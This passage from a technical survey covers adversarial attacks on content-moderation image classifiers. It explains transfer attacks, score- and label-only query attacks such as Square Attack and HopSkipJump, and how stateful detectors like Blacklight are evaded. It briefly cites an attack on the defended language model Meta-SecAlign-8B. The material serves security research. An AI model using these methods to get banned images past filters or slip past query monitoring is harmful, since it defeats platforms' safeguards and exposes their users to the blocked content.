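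The attack succeeded 63.9% of the time when the surrogate was built on Llama 3, a close relative of the target, and trained with a similar defense. It never succeeded with surrogates from the Mistral and Qwen families. Success rose to 78.3% on prompts that the search had not used when the attacker also had the target's weights and could run five more steps of the search. Withholding the weights therefore made only a modest difference when a close relative was available, although a longer white-box search might have widened the gap.

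Meta-SecAlign-8B's weights are public, but in the transfer tests the attacker could only send it prompts, as with a hosted model. The results suggest that a closed system is most exposed when it closely resembles a model that anyone can download. A company that takes an open model, trains it further and offers it through an API may be in that position. Keeping the open model's name secret would probably add little protection, because an attacker can prepare one string for each popular family and try them all. Shannon made the same argument about secret designs. A company that trained its own model from scratch is closer to the cases where no attack succeeded. However, those cases tested only one kind of attack, with surrogates from two families, so they are weak evidence that a better attack would also fail.

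### Defended and undefended models

Two models can also resemble each other because both have defenses against adversarial examples. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) measured how much this matters, using nine transfer attacks and 181 public image classifiers, of which 92 were undefended and 89 were defended models from RobustBench. Eighteen models served as surrogates and the other 163 as targets. The attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 on CIFAR-10 and up to 4 on ImageNet, and sent no queries before submitting the altered picture.

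The table gives the share of pictures that the targets misclassified, averaged over the nine attacks.

| Target | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 77.4% | 25.3% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 14.8% | 20.4% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 57.4% | 31.3% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 30.0% | 32.3% |

Attacks worked best when the surrogate matched the target. A mismatch weakened attacks most when the target was undefended. On CIFAR-10, using a defended surrogate against an undefended target cut the error rate from 77.4% to 25.3%, possibly because defended models learn to respond to similar features, so their gradients align better with one another than with those of undefended models.

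Hiding the weights gives an undefended filter little protection from the best of these attacks. The LGV attack made undefended CIFAR-10 models misclassify 98.4% of the pictures, close to the 100% that a white-box attack achieved on RobustBench's ordinary model at the same limit. LGV was almost as effective against undefended targets when it started from the most robust surrogate, perhaps because it first trains the surrogate further, which undoes its defense. On ImageNet, with the tighter limit, the best attack left undefended models with 28.9% accuracy, so hiding the weights preserved somewhat more accuracy there than on CIFAR-10. In both cases, the surrogates and targets generally learned from the same public data. A company that trains on its own data may be better protected, as some of Richards and colleagues' results suggest.

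Defended targets resisted attacks much better, but earlier tests probably exaggerated how much better. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) describes the common practice of computing the attack on a single undefended model, a ResNet-50. Fenaux and colleagues found that the best attack with an undefended surrogate added 4.6 percentage points to the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models, while the best attack with a defended surrogate added 17.2 points. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) also considers an attacker who uses robust models as surrogates and sends no queries.

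The attacker may not need an especially robust surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues compared ten defended CIFAR-10 models, from the least to the most robust, and found no strong relationship between a model's robustness and its usefulness as a surrogate. For each attack, the correlation was between −0.5 and 0.5. With only ten models, though, the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship.

### What it is worth to hide the defense

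Since matching helps, an attacker would like to know whether the image filter is defended. Fenaux and colleagues used game theory to measure how much this knowledge helps. The attacker chooses a defended or undefended surrogate, the operator chooses a defended or undefended filter, and the attacker's payoff is the filter's error rate. They compared a game in which neither side knows the other's choice with one in which the operator discloses his choice and the attacker responds to it. The difference in the attacker's payoff between the two games is what the attacker gains from disclosure.

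They solved the game for each attack separately. The simplified version below, offered only as an illustration, uses the ImageNet averages from Fenaux and colleagues' results:

| | Undefended filter | Defended filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Undefended surrogate** | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| **Defended surrogate** | 31.3% | 32.3% |

An operator who has to disclose his choice picks the defended filter. The attacker replies with a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 32.3%. If the operator can keep the choice secret, he does slightly better by leaving it to chance. Let $q$ be the probability that he uses the undefended filter. An attacker with an undefended surrogate can then expect an error rate of

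$$57.4q + 30.0(1-q)$$

and one with a defended surrogate can expect

$$31.3q + 32.3(1-q)$$

The operator minimizes the larger of these by setting $q = 2.3/28.4 \approx 0.081$, which makes them equal. The error rate is then 32.2% whichever surrogate the attacker chooses. Before rounding, this is 0.08 of a percentage point below 32.3%, so secrecy prevents about 8 errors in every 10,000 attacked pictures.

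The operator gains something on ImageNet only because undefended models are more accurate on ordinary pictures and so make slightly fewer errors against the wrong surrogate (31.3% compared with 32.3%). In the CIFAR-10 averages, the defended filter makes fewer errors against either surrogate, so the operator should always use it and gains nothing by hiding that he does.

When Fenaux and colleagues solved the game for each attack, disclosure helped the attacker with five of the nine attacks on CIFAR-10, by an average of 0.46 percentage points, and with six of the nine on ImageNet, by an average of 0.33 points. Including the attacks for which disclosure made no difference, the average gains were about 0.25 and 0.22 points. The largest gain for any single attack was 1.04 points. A real attacker could also choose which attack to use, and in that case disclosure gains the attacker nothing on CIFAR-10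 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security. Their results support this, but the effect is very small. The attacker's choice of defended surrogate made a bigger difference. Against defended ImageNet targets, the average error rate ranged from 31.8% to 32.7% across the three surrogates in the study.

The operator also doesn't need a secret design to get this benefit. In the illustration, he could publish both models' designs and the 8.1% probability, and the attacker still couldn't expect more than 32.2%. Only the result of the random draw has to stay secret. The operator who discloses does worse because the game requires him to commit to a single model and announce it. So the result fits the middle position, a public design with a small random secret, better than the case for hiding whether a defense exists.

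Even the random draw protects the operator only if attackers get few attempts, and in the game they get just one. If the filter draws again for every upload, an attacker can prepare a picture on an undefended surrogate and submit it 30 times. There is a 92% chance that at least one copy reaches the undefended model, which is far more likely to accept it. If the operator draws once and keeps the result, the attacker can upload two versions of the picture, one from each kind of surrogate, without knowing which model is in use.

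Secrecy could matter more to an operator who already runs an undefended filter and can't replace it. If attackers wrongly assume that the filter is defended, its error rate averages 31.3% instead of 57.4%. This operator also loses most of the advantage once an attacker tries both surrogates.

### Training against public surrogates

An operator can download the same public models as the attacker and train his filter to resist attacks computed on them. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) proposed such a defense in *PubDef*. They argued that attackers with full knowledge of the model are unrealistic and that a practical attacker would start from a public surrogate. They tested the defense with 24 public models and 11 attacks. On ImageNet, the defended model classified 62% of pictures correctly under the strongest transfer attack, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model.

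They also report almost no loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures. Such a defense can be worthwhile even when attacks are rare, judging by Raff and colleagues' comparison of errors and leaving aside the cost of training.

The formula for transfer suggests that such a defense could work by making the filter respond less to only those alterations that public surrogates' gradients point towards. But a small step in some other direction may still raise the loss sharply, and an attacker with the weights could find such directions. An attacker without the weights might also find some by using a surrogate unlike any of the public models, such as one trained on the filter's answers.

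The 62% and the 36% therefore belong to different security claims. Adversarial training is meant to resist attackers who have the weights, while Sitawarin and colleagues' defense is meant to resist those who don't. An operator who chooses Sitawarin and colleagues' defense can publish how the filter was trained but has to keep its weights secret. If they leak, the 62% is no longer a guide to how well the filter will do.

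## What an attacker can learn from the model's answers

An attacker who can upload pictures and see the answers can search for an adversarial example directly on the hidden filter, so he doesn't need a surrogate. The number of uploads he needs depends largely on whether the answers include a score.

### Estimating a gradient from scores

The simplest method measures the gradient one pixel value at a time. The attacker raises a single value by a small amount $h$ and uploads the picture, then lowers the same value by $h$ and uploads it again. If $f$ is the score and $e_i$ stands for a change of 1 in the $i$-th value alone, then

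$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x+he_i)-f(x-he_i)}{2h}$$

A colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values. Estimating one gradient with two queries per value takes 536,406 queries, and a gradient attack usually needs many steps.

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues avoided most of this cost by changing all the values at once. They drew a random direction $u$, a list with one random number for each pixel value, and queried the model with $x+\sigma u$ and $x-\sigma u$, where $\sigma$ is small. Suppose that the image filter gives these two pictures violence scores of 0.832 and 0.828. Moving along $u$ raises the score, so the attacker should move the other way, and the size of the difference shows how much weight this direction deserves. With $n$ directions, the estimate is

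$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x+\sigma u_i)-f(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

For small $\sigma$ this equals the true gradient on average, but a single estimate can be far off. The researchers used 50 queries per estimate, covering 25 directions and their opposites, which in 268,203 dimensions gives a cosine of only about 0.01 with the true gradient. By the formula for transfer attacks, a step along such an estimate has about 1% of the effect of a white-box step of the same length. The attack can still succeed because ordinary classifiers are very sensitive to white-box steps and the attacker can take hundreds of weak ones.

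The attack was targeted: it had to make the model choose a particular wrong class, picked at random from ImageNet's 1,000. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack fooled Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, on 99.2% of 1,000 pictures. It took a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to measure a single gradient one pixel value at a time.

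Many services return scores only for the few most likely classes, so an attacker who wants a photo of skiers labelled as a dog gets no score for "dog" to increase. Ilyas and colleagues therefore started with a picture of the target class and gradually changed it towards the original photo, while keeping the target class among the returned classes. When the model returned only its top class and that class's score, the attack succeeded 93.6% of the time with a median of 49,624 queries.

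They also tried this on Google Cloud Vision, which had no published list of its labels and returned lists of varying length, with confidence scores that didn't seem to be probabilities. After changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value, twice the earlier limit, the service labelled a photograph of skiers "dog" with 91% confidence. This is a single example, but the attack worked on a commercial model trained on private data.

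### Searching with squares

Square Attack, which defeated the keyed classifiers, doesn't estimate a gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, described a simple random search:

1. Cover the picture with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour by the full amount allowed.
2. Pick a square at random and, for each colour, raise or lower every pixel in it by the full amount relative to the original picture.
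3. Query the model and keep the change if it narrows the gap between the correct class's score and the next best.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the model makes a mistake.

On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the first squares are about 50 pixels wide. Squares work well because many image classifiers begin by passing a small square window over the picture, and a square patch completely fills more of these windows than any other shape of the same area. When Andriushchenko and colleagues instead changed the same number of randomly scattered pixels, each with its own sign, the average number of queries rose from 73 to 401.

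Those 73 queries were for untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the same limit of 12.8 per pixel value. The attack succeeded on every picture that the model had classified correctly, and the median was 11 queries. On another model, VGG-16, the median was one, so the stripes alone were enough to fool the model on at least half of the pictures.

The filter has only two answers, so any mistake on a violent picture is the one the attacker wants. The untargeted figures may still overstate how well he would do against the filter, because ImageNet has many similar classes and getting a model to confuse two breeds of dog counts as a success. Getting the filter to label a violent picture harmless could take a larger change to the picture or more queries.

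### Finding the boundary from labels

If the filter returns only "blocked" or "allowed", a decision-based attack usually starts from a picture the filter already allows and brings it closer to the violent picture the attacker wants to get through.

Suppose the attacker has a violent picture $x$ and a photograph of a beach $z$. He can blend them into

$$(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha z$$

which is the violent picture at $\alpha=0$ and the beach at $\alpha=1$. Somewhere in between, the answer changes. If it changes at 0.34, he can close in on that point by bisection, testing the middle of the remaining interval each time:

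| Upload | α | Answer | The answer changes between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Allowed | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | Blocked | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | Allowed | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | Blocked | 0.3125 and 0.375 |
| 5 | 0.34375 | Allowed | 0.3125 and 0.34375 |

Ten uploads narrow the interval to about 0.001, but the beach photograph still makes up more than a third of the last allowed blend. If the two photographs differ by 120 in some pixel value, the blend has changed that value by 41, far above a limit of 8. The attacker needs to find another point on the boundary closer to the violent picture.

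In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) looked for such points with a random walk called the Boundary Attack. It starts from random noise that the model misclassifies, or from a picture of the target class. At each step it tries a small random sideways move that keeps the same distance from the original, then a small move towards the original. It keeps the result if the model is still wrong and otherwise goes back. The attack adjusts the length of its sideways moves so that about half of them leave the model wrong. If far fewer do, the moves are too long for the local shape of the boundary.

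On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack made an average of 1.2 million queries before it stopped improving. DeepFool, a white-box attack, found changes of similar size by running the model forwards about 7 times and computing about 37 gradients. Brendel and colleagues note that an attacker who only wants a change too small to see can stop the Boundary Attack much sooner.

The random walk wastes queries because it learns almost nothing from the moves it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used those answers as well. Their attack, HopSkipJump, first finds a point $x_t$ on the boundary by bisection. It then tests $B$ random directions of length $\delta$ around that point and computes

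$$\hat v=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\phi(x_t+\delta u_b)\,u_b$$

where $\phi$ is $+1$ if the filter allows the altered picture and $-1$ if it blocks it. Directions that lead to "allowed" count in favour, and directions that lead to "blocked" count against, so the average points roughly straight across the boundary into the allowed region. The attack takes a step that way, halving the step if the filter blocks the result, and then bisects again between the new point and the violent picture. The new boundary point is usually closer to the violent picture. The first round tests 100 directions, and later rounds test more.

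A yes-or-no answer turns out to be nearly as useful as a score once the attacker has reached the boundary. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give a formula for the quality of such an estimate. With $q$ perpendicular random directions in $d$ dimensions, the expected squared cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is

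$$\frac{1}{d}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}(q-1)+1\right)$$

For 100 directions and 150,528 pixel values, the cosine is about 0.021. If the attacker could see exact scores for the same directions, the squared cosine would be $q/d$ and the cosine about 0.026, so labels alone give him about 80% of the alignment he would get from scores. His main disadvantage is that labels are this informative only at the boundary, which he has to keep finding again, whereas scores are useful anywhere.

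HopSkipJump needed far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack's random walk. With 1,000 queries, it fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier on about 70% of pictures without changing any pixel value by more than 8. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 to do as well. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, also describes HopSkipJump as the better of the two.

### How much more a label-only attack costs

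The table gives the number of queries at each level of access. In the rows with a 50% success rate, the size of the change is the median that Chen and colleagues reported, so half of the altered pictures were at least that close to the original.

| Attacker sees | Attack | Dataset and goal | Change per pixel value, out of 255 | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scores | Square Attack | ImageNet, untargeted | 12.8 | 11 (median) | 100% |
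| Label | HopSkipJump | ImageNet, untargeted | 14.5 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Label | HopSkipJump | ImageNet, untargeted | 4.3 | 5,000 | 50% |
| Label | Boundary Attack | ImageNet, untargeted | 7.7 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Label | HopSkipJump | CIFAR-10, untargeted | 8 | 1,000 | about 70% |
| All scores | Ilyas and colleagues | ImageNet, targeted | 12.8 | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
| Top score | Ilyas and colleagues | ImageNet, targeted | 12.8 | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% |
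| Label | Ilyas and colleagues | ImageNet, targeted | 12.8 | 2.7 million (median) | 90% |
| Label | HopSkipJump | ImageNet, targeted | 23.2 | 20,000 | 50% |

For untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, hiding the scores means an attacker needs roughly a hundred times as many queries. Square Attack, which uses the scores, fools the model on half of its pictures within 11 queries, while HopSkipJump, which uses only the labels, needs a little over 1,000 to do so under the same limit on the size of the change. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different pictures, and HopSkipJump tries to make the change as small as possible instead of stopping at a fixed limit. A label-only attack designed for a fixed limit would probably need fewer queries.

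For targeted attacks, the label-only method of Ilyas and colleagues needed 234 times as many queries as their method with all scores. To replace the missing scores, they made 50 copies of the picture with slight random noise and counted how many got the target label, so each score took 50 queries. That accounts for nearly all of the rise from 49,624 queries when the attacker sees only the top score to 2.7 million when the attacker sees only the label. HopSkipJump doesn't need to estimate scores this way, but after 20,000 queries its targeted changes to ImageNet pictures were still well above the size limit.

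The difference can determine whether an attack is affordable. Ilyas and colleagues mention Clarifai's filter for indecent pictures, which returned a probability and cost at least $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that price, 11,550 queries cost about $22 and 2.7 million cost nearly $6,500. Our image filter allows 1,000 uploads a day, so one account would need less than two weeks for the smaller attack and more than seven years for the larger one.

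The same limit does much less against untargeted attacks. Eleven uploads fit easily within one day's limit, and a little over 1,000 take an attacker with a single account into a second day. HopSkipJump leaves more traces because about half of its test pictures around the boundary get blocked, but this helps only if the company can connect those pictures with one another.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers in *SoK*. They found that with 10,000 queries, the best label-only targeted attack succeeded about 20% of the time, while targeted attacks that used all the scores succeeded nearly always.

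Hiding only some of the scores seems to help much less. When the model returned its top class with a score, a label-only attack that ignored the score mostly did better than two attacks designed to use it, including the researchers' own adaptation of Square Attack. An operator who returns only the top score out of hundreds of classes may therefore reveal little that current attacks can exploit. This doesn't apply to a filter with two classes. If it returns 0.83 for "violent", the attacker knows that "harmless" has 0.17 and so has both scores.

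Researchers disagree about whether deployed models more often return scores or only labels. Brendel and colleagues wrote that real applications rarely reveal scores, and Xu and colleagues say that cloud vision services often return only a label. Suya and colleagues think commercial services most likely return scores for the top few classes, yet they found only one attack in their survey that was designed for that case. Clarifai did return scores when Brendel and colleagues attacked its brand and celebrity recognition models, but their attack used only the labels.

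### Label-only attacks in 2025 and 2026

Since HopSkipJump, researchers have been reducing the number of queries that label-only attacks need. One approach searches for the direction in which the attacker has to move the shortest distance from the violent picture before the filter allows it. Measuring that distance takes a whole bisection, but comparing a new direction with the best one so far takes one query. If the best direction reaches the boundary at a distance of 10, the attacker moves 10 along the new direction and uploads the result. If the filter allows it, the new direction is at least as good. *ADBA* (2024) goes further and compares directions at an approximate boundary, without bisecting to the exact one.

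An attacker can use a surrogate model to choose which directions to try. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) mixed the gradients of surrogate models with random directions and used the hidden model's labels to decide how much to trust each. They report needing fewer queries than 11 earlier attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Xu and colleagues added momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and claim to beat 13. In both cases, the attack's developers ran the comparison themselves. Returning only labels still slows these attacks, but less when the attacker has a good surrogate.

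*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) reports success rates at several query limits. These are its results for a ResNet-50, taking the better of the new attack's two versions at each limit:

| Query limit | HopSkipJump | Best other earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5% | 9.0% | 18.0% |
| 500 | 8.0% | 18.0% | 34.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 26.0% | 44.5% |
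| 5,000 | 10.0% | 61.5% | 67.5% |

HopSkipJump does much worse here than Chen and colleagues' results suggest, so this test probably allowed smaller changes or was poorly suited to that attack. The order of the attacks is more informative than the percentages. The new attack's advantage is greatest when queries are scarce. At 500 queries it nearly doubles the best earlier result, but at 5,000 it adds only six percentage points. If this holds for other models, operators with strict query limits have lost the most protection. But at 100 queries, the new attack still fails on more than four pictures in five.

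Targeted label-only attacks remain an active topic, and *GuidedRay* (2026) is a recent method for them.

### Defenses that hide gradients but not answers

Some defenses stop gradient attacks without moving the boundary, so an attacker who only needs answers can get past them. Defensive distillation is a well-known example. A classifier computes a raw number for each class and then converts these numbers into probabilities. With two classes and a gap of $s$ between the raw numbers, the probability of the leading class is

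$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s/T}}$$

where $T$ is a setting called the temperature. Defensive distillation trains the model at a high temperature and runs it at $T=1$. Suppose that the training temperature is 20 and some picture has a gap of 100. During training, $p$ is 0.993. When the model is in use, $p$ differs from 1 by only about $4\times10^{-44}$, which the computer rounds away. If the attacker narrows the gap from 100 to 99, the probability is still exactly 1, so the gradient is zero and he can't tell that he has made progress. An attack that works from the returned probability has the same problem. But the label changes where the gap reaches zero, at either temperature.

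As Brendel and colleagues recount, this defense at first reduced the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then raised it back to almost 100% by computing gradients from the raw numbers. The Boundary Attack needs neither the raw numbers nor the probabilities. On handwritten digits, the changes it found, measured as a distance, were only 8% larger for the distilled model than for an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10 they were about 50% larger, but still tiny.

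Defenses can also hide gradients by accident. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a digit classifier trained to resist attacks that limit the change to each pixel, but their attacks instead limited the overall distance between the original and altered images. With that limit set at 2.5, a white-box gradient attack with 100 random starting points reduced the classifier's accuracy to 36.0%, while a single run of Square Attack, which uses only the model's output scores, reduced it to 2.4%. Other score-based attacks were less effective, and one left accuracy at 94.9%, so a defense that withstands one query attack may still fail against another.

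Queries give the attacker no such advantage when a model is robust and its gradients are usable. At the per-pixel limit the same classifier was trained for, Square Attack left it with 88.25% accuracy, almost the same as the best white-box result of 88.13%.

### Comparisons that overrate or underrate attacks

Researchers usually compare a new attack with earlier ones on the same few models, and Suya and colleagues found that such comparisons can mislead in both directions. In one paper, a new attack that used four surrogates had beaten Square Attack, which used none. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same surrogates in the simplest way they could. They tried a transfer attack first and ran Square Attack only on the pictures for which it failed:

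| Attack | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| New attack with surrogates | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer attack, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

The combination needed less than a tenth as many queries as the new attack. An operator who set a limit of 1,000 queries based on the published averages would have underestimated an attacker with good surrogates.

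Researchers can also underrate attacks by stopping them too early. An attacker can work on a surrogate without querying the target, so he has little reason to stop after 40 steps, which Suya and colleagues took as the usual number for targeted transfer attacks. One such attack succeeded less than 20% of the time after 40 steps and nearly 80% when it ran for longer. Most attacks improved with more steps, but one attack on an adversarially trained model did best after about ten steps and then got worse. The attacker can't see this decline because his results on the surrogate keep improving.

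However, many published success rates come from easy tests. Suya and colleagues note that nearly every attack succeeds almost 100% of the time against an ordinary model when the permitted change is large enough. When they halved the maximum change to each pixel value from 16 to 8, some success rates fell below 60%.

Most of the query counts above come from public research models, and commercial models may be harder to fool. Brendel and colleagues found Clarifai's models harder to attack than models trained on ImageNet. A few of the altered brand pictures were as close to the originals as in their ImageNet tests, but most needed changes 100 to 300 times as large, and some of those had slightly visible noise. They still judged most of the altered pictures close to indistinguishable from the originals.

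## Whether query limits and monitoring can be enforced

Published query counts apply to an attacker who can send as many queries as he needs and whose queries nobody compares. The owner of a hosted filter sees every upload, so he can cap the number per account, close accounts that behave suspiciously, and look for the pattern that an attack leaves. An attacker using HopSkipJump, for example, uploads hundreds of slightly different versions of one violent picture, which an honest user has little reason to do.

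### Comparing uploads within one account

Stateful detection looks for this pattern by comparing each query with earlier ones instead of judging it alone. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built what they believed was the first such detector for adversarial examples. For each account, it works like this:

1. A small neural network called an encoder turns the uploaded picture into a list of 256 numbers, which the service stores.
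2. The detector finds the 50 stored lists closest to the new one and averages their distances from it.
3. If the average falls below a threshold, the service treats the upload as part of an attack, clears the account's history and closes the account.

Chen and colleagues trained the encoder to give similar lists to pictures that look alike to people, so that rotating or brightening a picture doesn't make it count as new. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures, sent in random order, would cause a false alarm.

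The detector was tested on CIFAR-10 against targeted label-only attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Boundary Attack always succeeded, but it took 14,720 queries on average and set off the detector 288 times. The attacker loses an account with each detection, and so would need about 288 accounts to alter one picture. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues took 325,200 queries and set off the detector 6,377 times. Both attacks were detected about once every 51 queries, which is the highest rate possible because the detector needs 50 earlier queries for comparison.

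An attacker who knows about the detector can disguise his queries. Chen and colleagues' most successful disguise used a second neural network to redraw each picture so that the detector would not match it to earlier queries, while usually keeping its label. The attack then succeeded 76% of the time and set off the detector 97 times. A detector that compared raw pixel values would have caught it only 12 times. Someone with a single account could instead wait for the service to delete his old queries. If the service keeps queries for 100 hours, avoiding 97 detections takes more than a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries, he can replace them by submitting random pictures, but at Google's price at the time, $1.50 per 1,000 queries, this raises the cost of one adversarial example from about $20 to about $1,500.

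In these tests the attacker knew the method but not the encoder, which the operator keeps secret. He can learn about the encoder by watching which query gets an account closed, but Chen and colleagues calculated that even the best choice of queries would reveal only about 5.6 bits of information per account. They also suggested closing accounts only at fixed query counts, each 10% higher than the last. Then the attacker can't tell which query triggered the closure, and the delay gives him at most 10% more queries.

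### One store for all accounts

Needing ninety-seven accounts may not hinder an attacker much. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) assumes that an attacker has many accounts and network addresses and switches to a new one whenever he loses one. Its detector therefore keeps a single record of queries for all users. When a query matches an earlier one, the service refuses to answer it but leaves the account open. This also makes false alarms less harmful, because an honest user has to upload a picture again instead of losing his account. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, an honest user who uploads 1,000 pictures has a 63% chance of causing at least one false alarm.

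Blacklight stores a fingerprint of each picture. It first rounds the pixel values to steps of 50, so that tiny changes mostly disappear. It then splits the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture into 3,053 overlapping groups of 20, each starting one value after the previous group. It converts each group into a large number using a one-way function and keeps the 50 largest results as the fingerprint. Two pictures match if they share more than 25 of these numbers.

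The function also includes a random number that only the operator knows, and the operator can change it every day when emptying the store. Blacklight therefore has a public design and a small, replaceable secret, as the middle position recommends. Without the secret, an attacker can't predict which groups will end up in the fingerprint.

A rough calculation shows how much he has to change a picture for it to count as new. Suppose that the pixel values are spread evenly and that he randomly raises or lowers each one by 1. About one value in 50 then rounds to a different step, so a group of 20 stays the same with probability

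$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

About 33 of the 50 numbers match, so the service rejects the picture. If he changes each value by 2, the probability is $0.96^{20} \approx 0.44$. Only about 22 numbers match, so the service usually answers.

Attacks not adapted to Blacklight mostly make smaller changes than this between queries. Li and colleagues ran five attacks on four image datasets, and Blacklight detected every attempt, usually within seven queries, though the Boundary Attack took up to 48 on average. It flagged 96.4% of HopSkipJump's queries on CIFAR-10 and 98.3% on ImageNet. When the service rejected flagged queries, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. The false alarm rate stayed below 0.1%.

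Li and colleagues also tested the 2019 detector on CIFAR-10. It flagged less than 2% of the queries, and 78% to 100% of the attacks succeeded. But the detector can flag at most one query in 51, because each flag was meant to make the attacker lose an account. Li and colleagues treat new accounts as free, so the two results differ largely because the researchers disagree about what an account costs.

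### Using rejections to guide the attack

An attacker whose query is rejected learns that it was too close to an earlier one. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, used this information to adapt six existing attacks. Each adapted attack first tries changes of different sizes to find the smallest that the service usually answers. It then searches with changes of about that size, and whenever a query is rejected, the attack draws another at random. The table shows results against Blacklight for five of the attacks, none of which succeeded in its original form.

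| Attack | Attacker sees | Goal | Success on CIFAR-10 | Queries | Success on ImageNet | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | Scores | Targeted | 99% | 1,540 | 100% | 10,551 |
| Square Attack | Scores | Untargeted | 93% | 218 | 84% | 173 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | Targeted | 82% | 1,615 | 50% | 27,620 |
| SurFree | Label | Untargeted | 81% | 145 | 93% | 1,006 |
| Boundary Attack | Label | Untargeted | 98% | 3,302 | 38% | 4,262 |

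The query counts are averages over successful attempts only, so they understate how many queries an attacker needs when attempts often fail. Even so, Feng and colleagues estimate that evading the detectors adds only $1 to $18 to the price of an attack. They also made Blacklight stricter and report that attack success rates stayed high.

The attacker doesn't need Blacklight's secret number, just as Square Attack didn't need the key of the keyed classifiers. He can tell from Blacklight's responses whether his last change was large enough. Li and colleagues had considered returning misleading answers instead, but this takes more computation, and the service must avoid giving an attacker a correct answer by accident.

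If a service closes accounts when it detects an attack, an attacker can no longer learn from a rejected query without losing an account. Feng and colleagues ran ordinary attacks against the 2019 detector and switched accounts whenever one was closed. Square Attack needed two accounts and HopSkipJump needed 21, compared with 97 for the best attack in 2019. The detector still closed an account roughly every 50 queries, but HopSkipJump needed only 1,063 queries. An attack that needs fewer queries will need proportionally fewer accounts.

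Later detectors look at more than the similarity of two queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) analyses the balance between catching attacks and raising false alarms. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) argues that comparing a new query with one earlier query at a time is unreliable, because honest queries are sometimes unexpectedly similar and attackers can keep just outside the threshold. (Someone who uploads ten photographs of the same birthday cake might set off such a detector.)

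*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) adds a second signal, the order of the model's answers. An attacker's scores tend to be related because each query builds on the last, while an honest user's scores vary irregularly. The paper also tests this defense on adaptive attacks, but the defense's own designers chose them. Blacklight also withstood the countermeasures its designers tried, and Feng and colleagues later broke it.

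### What a blocked upload costs

A simpler monitor ignores similarity and counts how often the filter blocks an account's uploads. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argued that this count matters more to an attacker than the total number of queries. They wrote his cost as

$$\text{cost} = c_0\,Q_{\text{total}} + c_{\text{flagged}}\,Q_{\text{flagged}}$$

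where $Q_{\text{total}}$ is the number of queries, $Q_{\text{flagged}}$ the number that the filter blocks, $c_0$ the small cost of any query, and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the extra cost of a blocked one. They estimated the ratio of the two costs from the published rules of social media sites. Facebook let users upload up to 1,000 photographs to an album, while Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten. On such a site a blocked picture costs an attacker perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an accepted one.

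Most attacks do badly by this measure. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 8 per pixel value, HopSkipJump needed a median of 3,591 queries, half of which would have been blocked. RayS, another label-only attack, needed only 328 queries, but 74% would have been blocked. Attacks that use scores usually start from the violent picture, so the filter blocks every upload until the attack succeeds. Square Attack's median of 11 queries on ResNet-50 would mean ten blocked uploads, enough for a 30-day restriction under Meta's rules.

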